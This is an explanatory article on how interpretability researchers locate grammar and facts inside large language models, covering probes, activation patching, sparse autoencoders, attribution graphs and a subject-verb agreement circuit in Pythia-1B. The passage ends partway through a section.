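# How large language models represent grammar, facts and reasoning, and how the findings have been used to improve them

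## How a language model computes and what it means to locate knowledge in it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes, for each entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The trained model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody programmed in the rules of English or a table of capital cities. Interpretability researchers look for the internal parts and patterns of activity that produce these completions. Some use their findings to correct a wrong fact or change how a model reasons.

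The sentence about the keys is a good test case because the verb has to agree with the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is".

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here, one for each of the five words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", a plain feed-forward network). Both parts compute a new vector and add it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call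 this running total the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. For layer l:

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the hidden state entering the layer, a(l) the attention output and m(l) the MLP output.

Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes weights A(i,j) that set how much token i takes from token j, where j is the same token or an earlier one. The head's output at token i is the sum over j of A(i,j) · W · x(j), where x(j) is the vector at token j and W is a matrix that determines what the head copies and in which direction it adds the copy. The MLP layer works on each token separately. Each of its neurons computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. Some researchers interpret this as a key-value memory.

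After the last layer L, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by an output matrix. The result is one score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only ever adds, the final hidden state is the starting vector plus every output along the way. Write u for the difference between the output matrix's rows for "are" and "is". Then:

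logit(are) − logit(is) = u · x(0) + Σ u · a(l) + Σ u · m(l)

Every term belongs to one component, and a(l) splits into one term per head, so a researcher can list which components push towards "are" and which towards "is". But transformers also rescale the stream before using it, and the scale depends on everything in the stream, which makes the contributions harder to separate. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out, while others hold the scale fixed at its value for the prompt being studied.

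The model's structure implies that at least one attention head has to carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", either directly or through the words in between. The starting vector at "cabinet" depends only on that token, and so does anything the MLP layers could add there on their own. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which.

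The sum leaves out indirect influence. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", and a much later MLP layer uses it to make "are" more likely. The head's term in the sum may be close to zero even though the answer depends on the head.

### Three senses of "located"

A claim that a model's knowledge of a fact or rule is located in a particular place can mean three things, and some of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

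Representational localization means that one can recover the knowledge from a small set of internal units, such as a few neurons or a single direction in the hidden state. Reading the subject's number from ten neurons at "cabinet" shows this only in a weak sense, since the same information may be just as readable elsewhere. A stronger claim requires a comparison with other sets of the same size. Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in a specified way, for example from "are" to "is", while the model otherwise works as before. Editable localization means that updating a small region of the weights, which persist from one prompt to the next, changes the knowledge without affecting unrelated knowledge. Showing that the region is special requires trying the same method and size of update on other regions.

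None of these implies another. For example, a speedometer shows a car's speed, but bending its needle does not slow the car. A block under the accelerator pedal limits the car's speed, but that does not mean the speed is stored under the pedal.

### Reading a hidden state

A probe is the simplest reading tool. The researcher collects hidden states from one layer and one token position over many sentences, labels each with the property of interest (such as whether the subject is singular or plural), and trains a small classifier on them. A linear probe computes w · x + b and classifies the subject as plural if the result is positive. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy at "cabinet" shows that the number of the subject is available there in a simple form, provided that the test sentences include cases where the two nouns differ in number.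 Otherwise, the probe may have learned the number of "cabinet" instead. Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that the model never uses, because the probe's training does not depend on what later layers do with that information.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of next tokens. It needs no training. Applying it at "cabinet" after each layer shows the depth at which "are" overtakes "is". If "are" ranks higher, the hidden state already encodes that preference in directions the output matrix uses. A negative result is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because earlier layers may encode it in directions that the output matrix does not convert into a higher score for "are".

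Researchers have built many variants to get around this problem, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges them in a family tree. Recent work often uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which in this case describes how small changes in a hidden state affect the computation downstream. Averaging it over many token positions gives one linear map per layer for translating hidden states into tokens. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's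 reasoning more reliably than the original did.

Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), uses the model itself to translate a hidden state into text. The researcher takes a hidden state from one prompt, inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt designed to elicit a description, and lets the model continue. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) characterises the output as human-interpretable text generated from the computation after the insertion. If the researcher inserted the hidden state of "keys" and the model described several metal objects for opening locks, this would indicate that the state carries both meaning and number. However, the second prompt and the layers after the insertion contribute knowledge of their own, so a fluent description may contain information that the hidden state did not.

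### Removing and replacing activity

All of these methods observe the model without changing it. To find out whether the model uses the information they detect, a researcher has to intervene in its computation. *PatchLens* (2026) uses this distinction to separate the logit lens, which observes, from activation patching, which intervenes.

Ablation sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. If ablating one head removes most of the preference for "are", the model needed that head on this prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both versions are blunt because they remove everything the component carried, so they can't distinguish a head that signals that the text is English from one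 that signals that a noun phrase has just ended.

Ablation can also understate a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When one of these heads is ablated, a backup head that normally does little takes over part of its job. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so ablation showed only roughly a third of the original head's real effect.

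Researchers also use ablation in reverse to test a circuit, a connected set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour. They average out everything except the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is a score such as logit(are) − logit(is), and "nothing" is the model with every candidate component averaged out. A perfect circuit scores 1, and its complement, put through the same formula, scores 0.

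Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different, carefully chosen prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs. For the running example they would go like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and record the output.
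3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

With D for logit(are) − logit(is), the indirect effect of component c is

IE(c) = D(patched at c) − D(corrupted)

and dividing by D(clean) − D(corrupted) puts it on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. With invented numbers: if D is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the effect is 3 out of a possible 5, or 0.6.

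The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Swapping "keys" for "key" exposes components that respond to number, but not those that detect that a verb is due, because a verb is due in both prompts. The direction of patching also matters, because patching clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone does not make C fire, because B is still corrupted, and the same is true of restoring B alone, so the sufficiency test misses both. Corrupting either one stops C from firing, so the necessity test finds both. If C needs only one of the two, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test misses them.

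The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the key words with similar ones to adding random noise to their vectors, as in causal tracing, an influential technique for studying factual recall. For facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peaks. On the sentences about John and Mary, the two methods picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on real text, and they recommend replacement, though they do not claim that the noise results are illusory.

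Patching just one direction of an activation, instead of the whole activation, can also mislead researchers. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the output but stays at 0 on ordinary text. A plural sentence therefore gives (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0). A researcher then patches along the diagonal between the two axes, copying the plural sentence's value on that diagonal into the singular sentence. This moves the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second coordinate is no longer 0, the output flips, and the diagonal appears to be where the model stores number, even though the model does not use it that way on ordinary text.

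### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Every experiment so far depends on a choice of what unit to study. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many researchers stopped using them from about 2020 because a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the interference between features stays tolerable if only a few are active at a time. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector x is a sum x = Σ a(j) f(j), with many more feature directions f(j) than dimensions and nearly all the strengths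 a(j) equal to zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes a hidden state x, computes a much longer list of strengths z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the input as x̂ = W₂z + b₂. The columns of W₂ are the learned features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many hidden states. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, the second punishes the total amount of activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer versions fix the number of active features directly. For "cabinet" in the running example, the output would be a short list of active features with their strengths, drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands. A researcher looks at which texts activate each one and gives it a name, perhaps "plural subject, verb due". Whether the model uses the feature takes a further test by ablation or patching.

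A dictionary with low reconstruction error may still be the wrong one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

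On real models, whose true features are unknown, the same team compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with restricted versions, in which part of the network was fixed at or near its random starting values and only the rest was trained. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the ordinary versions' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This does not show that every feature is an artefact, but it does show that a good score on these tests does not prove that a dictionary matches the model's own units.

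Causal tests on individual features have given more positive results, but these also depend on which sparse autoencoder supplies the features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested features tied to a single token in six models and three families of autoencoder, and found that ablating such a feature lowered its token's logit. But in the same model, a token's feature could be necessary in one family of autoencoder and redundant in another.

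### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one leads to the next. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built what they call attribution graphs. The basic part is a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what an MLP layer will output instead of rebuilding its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

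z(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l)) and ŷ(l) = Σ V(k→l) z(k), summed over layers k up to l

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. ŷ(l) is the prediction of the true MLP output y(l). Training again minimises the squared error between the two plus a penalty on activity.

Ameisen and colleagues then replace the MLP layers with these features. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at their observed values and add an error term wherever the features don't fully reproduce the MLP output. The features then affect one another linearly, so the influence of feature s on feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight, and the influences on t add up to its input. The result is a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through features to the predicted word. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.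 In the running example, we would hope to see a path from "keys", through a plural feature, to a feature that promotes "are".

Agreement also exposes the method's largest gap. The graph can show that a head carried the plural from "keys" to the end of the prompt, but because attention is frozen, it cannot show why the head drew on "keys" rather than "cabinet". The substitution is also rough. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced that model's top prediction on only 50 percent of test prompts, which were chosen to leave out the easy ones. The graph may also describe a different computation that gives the same result. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known, where the transcoders rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual sparsity penalty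 can encourage this, which is a problem for studying multi-step reasoning.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. They developed the method at Anthropic, an AI company. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved its main effort from decomposing whole models to monitoring and investigating misbehaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

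### The dispute over single neurons

The difficulty of validating learned dictionaries is a reason to reconsider neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in 2026. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. They measured the activations before that mixing and found circuits a hundred times smaller. When they also used a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, which matches sparse autoencoders without the need to train a dictionary.

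*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes much further, arguing that the field misread the original evidence for superposition in image models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find that evidence. In the best-known example, a network appeared to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to extract, but re-examination found no later neuron that extracts it. For language models, Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job. Most of the others seem to him to have started with one job and expanded into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

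Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements, though from a single model. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on every pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish with 95 percent accuracy between passages that make a neuron fire and random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

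*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) studies neurons by what they add to the residual stream rather than by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* therefore treats a neuron as a fixed vector that the context switches on.

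Objections so far concern the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. As models in the Gemma 3 family get larger, the share of neurons they need falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's reported figure of 7.8 percent also left out a block of neurons that is active on every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. So each neuron may be easy to describe, but the computation behind one word still involves far more neurons than anyone can follow. The 200 neurons for agreement don't contradict this, because they account only for the choice between two verb forms and not for everything else the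 model computes at that token.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one of several explanations for neurons that respond to unrelated features, and that it can also occur when each neuron responds to just one. The residual stream is an example. According to Elhage and colleagues, one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and halfway up a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have already added their vectors to it. Those vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so their contributions overlap in the stream even if each neuron responds to a single feature. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating it and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful,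 and a researcher who wants to find grammar in a hidden state has to search for directions.

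## Sentence structure in the hidden states

Linguists draw the grammatical links in a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet work", the root is the verb "work". "Keys" attaches to "work" as its subject, "cabinet" attaches to "keys", and "the" and "to" attach to their nouns. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Keys" is one link from "work" although three words separate them, and "cabinet" is two links from "work" although it comes right before it.

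Two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1, so the distances between all pairs of words determine the tree. A researcher can therefore search the hidden states for distances instead of a tree.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this with a single matrix B. Write h(i) for the hidden state of word i at one layer, and d(i,j) for the distance between words i and j in the tree. The method has four steps:

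1. Run the model on sentences that already have hand-drawn trees and store the hidden states.
2. For every pair of words in a sentence, compute the predicted distance ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖², the squared length of the difference after multiplying by B.
3. Adjust B, leaving the model itself alone, to minimise the average error |d(i,j) − ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²| over all pairs.
4. On new sentences, connect the words with the set of links that has the smallest total predicted distance (a minimum spanning tree), and count how many of the true links it contains.

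Suppose hidden states had only three coordinates, and the third recorded a word's position in the sentence. Let "keys" be (0, 0, 2), "cabinet" (1, 0, 5) and "work" (0, 1, 6). Let B keep only the first two coordinates.

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| keys, work | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| cabinet, work | 2 | 3 | 2 |

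Before B is applied, the spanning tree wrongly links "cabinet" to "work". Afterwards, it correctly links both words to "keys". In a real model, training has to find the directions that B should keep.

The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance between two words equal to the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't match the number of links when a word has three neighbours, because each pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of it. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

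Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for the older network ELMo and for BERT, a transformer that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides of them. They found none for simple baselines, such as vectors that represent each word without its context. A second matrix recovered how deep each word sits in the tree, which gives the links a direction. The original probe does not identify the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends it to a polar probe, which identifies the type from the angle between two words.

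### What the probe finds in newer models

Most current models are decoders, which compute each word's hidden state from only that word and the ones before it. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered links far better than either the raw hidden states or a rule based on how close the words are. The predictability of the words barely affected the probes' results, which suggests that they detect more than familiar word combinations.

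However, the probes had a strong bias towards nearby words. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 once the two were three words apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to attach the verb to both nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that B may be biased because most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, that the model may encode syntax in a curved shape that no linear map can capture, or that the model may encode the tree imperfectly.

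The probe's accuracy also varies widely between types of link, which a single score doesn't show. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each type separately in five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter decoder GPT-J. The probe did best on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". These clause links are about as common as passive auxiliaries, so frequency doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap is explained by the distance between the linked words and the variety of words that others attach to. Neither should matter much if the model stored "subject of" as a fully abstract relation. The patterns disappeared in a control model trained on shuffled sentences.

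### Do layers go from grammar to meaning?

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied which of BERT's layers make different kinds of linguistic information available. Older language software worked in stages. It first labelled each word's class (noun, verb and so on), then parsed the sentence, then identified who did what to whom, and finally determined which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues found roughly the same order in BERT, from its earlier layers to its later ones.

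Their measure is the expected layer. Let S(l) be the score of a probe that may use a weighted average of all layers up to l, and let L be the last layer. Then

expected layer = Σ l · [S(l) − S(l−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

If the score is 50 percent at layer 0 and then 80, 90 and 90 percent at layers 1 to 3, the expected layer is (1 · 30 + 2 · 10 + 3 · 0) / 40 = 1.25. The measure is an average, so it doesn't imply that one kind of processing ends in one layer before another starts in the next. A property may also have a high expected layer only because its examples involve distant words.

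*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the same measure to parts of the tree. In BERT, the links inside subject and object phrases appeared in lower layers than the links joining those phrases to the main verb, which suggests that the model assembles sentences from the bottom up.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter decoder DeepSeek-V3. They paired sentences that have the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", and compared them with pairs of paraphrases. They measured whether the two sentences in a pair had similar neighbours among the model's hidden states, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Pairs with matching syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early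 layers and high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Meaning still appears later than syntax, but syntax doesn't fade when meaning appears. Sentences with the same sequence of word classes don't always have the same syntactic tree, however, so the test can't separate the first two stages that Tenney and colleagues distinguished.

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to remove each kind of information. They averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same word classes to get a syntax vector s, and those of translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. To remove syntax from a sentence vector x, they subtracted the part that points along s:

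x′ = x − (x · s / ‖s‖²) s

Removing the syntax vector lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the sequence of word classes from 85 to 10 percent, while removing the meaning vector left it at 85 percent. Removing meaning lowered the rate at which a sentence's paraphrase was found among the top three candidates from 85 to 66 percent, while removing syntax raised it to 90 percent. The separation is incomplete, because removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar by the neighbour measure.

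### Has the probe learned the task itself?

For a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a matrix B with 64 rows contains about 262,000 trainable numbers. With that many, a probe might learn grammar from its training labels and use the hidden states only to identify the words. For instance, a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs. Train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, any success must come from memorising words. Then

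selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which is one reason why researchers prefer them.

A low selectivity score can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that steers a language model to produce the labels itself. It reached 74 percent on the random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

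Researchers still use the idea, but they now design the control to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from written-out reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Later states succeed less often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

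### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a selective probe may pick up information that the model does not use. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP. This test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of them grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Differences in probe score explained only about 5 percent of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. On some of the hardest pairs, the researchers also checked whether the probe found the relevant link between words, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40 to 60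 percent of the time.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that a model can encode who performs an action but still answer incorrectly. The person meant to leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". Qwen3-14B Instruct picked the right paraphrase for 96 percent of the "told" type and 58 percent of the "promised" type, whereas a linear probe identified the right person every time for both. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best result over many layers and input combinations on only 48 sentences. Even so, the model's errors occur where the nearest noun is the wrong answer, which suggests that it chooses the nearest noun despite having the right information.

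A more direct test is to delete the property and see whether the predictions suffer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, explain the usual removal method, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as whether a word is a noun. Its weights form a direction w.
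2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that points along w, as in the formula above.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.

The model then continues from the altered hidden states. If its word predictions get worse, the model was probably using the property. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

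Removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still encode the property in another form. It also deletes any other information in the same directions, so a fair test compares the result with that of removing an equal number of random directions. As with added noise, the altered states may be unlike any that occurred during the model's training.

### How syntax forms during training

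One way to avoid the last problem is to intervene during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained BERT models from scratch and tracked attention heads that specialise in grammatical links, for example by attending from a verb to its object. At each stage, they used the attention weights to construct a tree of these links and scored it against the correct tree.

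For a while these patterns were nearly absent. Then, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, they appeared abruptly while the prediction error dropped steeply. BLiMP accuracy jumped shortly afterwards. The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention patterns, but both could also follow from some third change. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective:

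loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i,j)

The sum runs over grammatically linked words, and γ(i,j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
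| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. Models penalised for syntactic attention still scored 0.67, while guessing would score 0.5. The penalty also blocks the most direct route for passing information between linked words, so part of the drop in grammar scores may have little to do with syntax. Rewarding syntactic attention did not change grammar scores and made prediction much worse.

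More surprisingly, briefly suppressing the patterns at the start of training gave a slightly better model (last row), although the advantage was no longer significant when training ran longer. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that crowds out another useful one if the model learns it too early. The models did worst when the suppression ended just as the other strategy was taking hold.

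Evidence from decoders also suggests that syntax forms early in training. Acevedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on saved training stages of Pythia-6.9B. Very early in training, the syntax vectors alone accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the sentence vectors, while the share of the meaning vectors grew gradually later. The July 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a similar progression across many studies, in which models first learn frequent words and short word sequences, and handle rare words and long-distance links only later. The survey warns that good benchmark scores during training don't prove that a model has learned an abstract rule unless the ability also holds up with unfamiliar words and sentence structures.

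## How models enforce agreement and other rules of grammar

A model can choose the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" without the whole syntactic tree. It only has to register at "keys" that the subject is plural, carry that information to "cabinet", and use it there to make "are" more likely than "is". Researchers have traced these steps in small models. They know less about how models apply other rules of grammar, but they have tested which of those rules depend on the same parts of a model.

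### The path from subject to verb

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights and 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. They found a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head that accounts for most of the agreement in sentences like this one:

1. At "keys", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 strengthen the information that the noun is plural.
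2. At "cabinet", head 7 of layer 13 copies this information from "keys".
3. Also at "cabinet", eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to what the head has copied. Some of them favour the correct verb form, while others work against it.

The circuit starts at layer 1 because ablating the MLP in layer 0 damages the model too broadly for a useful test. Yao and colleagues suspect that this first MLP creates the number signal and that the circuit only passes it on.

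To test the circuit, they measured the gap G = log p(is) − log p(are), which should be positive after "The key to the cabinet" and negative after "The keys to the cabinet". For the singular prompt, they then calculated

necessity = [G − G(ablated)] / G

sufficiency = [G − G(swapped)] / [G − G(plural)]

G(ablated) is the gap when the circuit is set to its average activity. G(swapped) is the gap when the circuit is given its activity from the plural prompt, and G(plural) is the gap on the plural prompt. Over 192 pairs of sentences, G averaged 3.48 and G(plural) averaged −3.48. Ablation reduced the gap to 0.76, so necessity was 2.72 / 3.48, or 78 percent. Swapping changed it to −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 percent. Including every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit has, raised necessity only to 83 percent and sufficiency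 only to 88 percent.

The signal inside the attention head is even simpler. The head handles 256 numbers per token, and Yao and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to find the one direction in that space that matters most for agreement. Swapping or ablating this direction had about as much effect as swapping or ablating the whole head, while changing the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the direction works only by activating an unused pathway, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because the real signal would then still be in the other 255 dimensions.

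Yao and colleagues selected the neurons using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, but the circuit was about as necessary and sufficient on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It failed when they appended an adverb. It is also incomplete, since a second head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition encode grammatical number. The researchers picked some neurons by hand, so a different set might work equally well.

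### Plural as the marked form

The ten neurons at the subject are strongly active on plural nouns, but about as inactive on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. The circuit therefore seems to detect plurals and treat everything else as singular.

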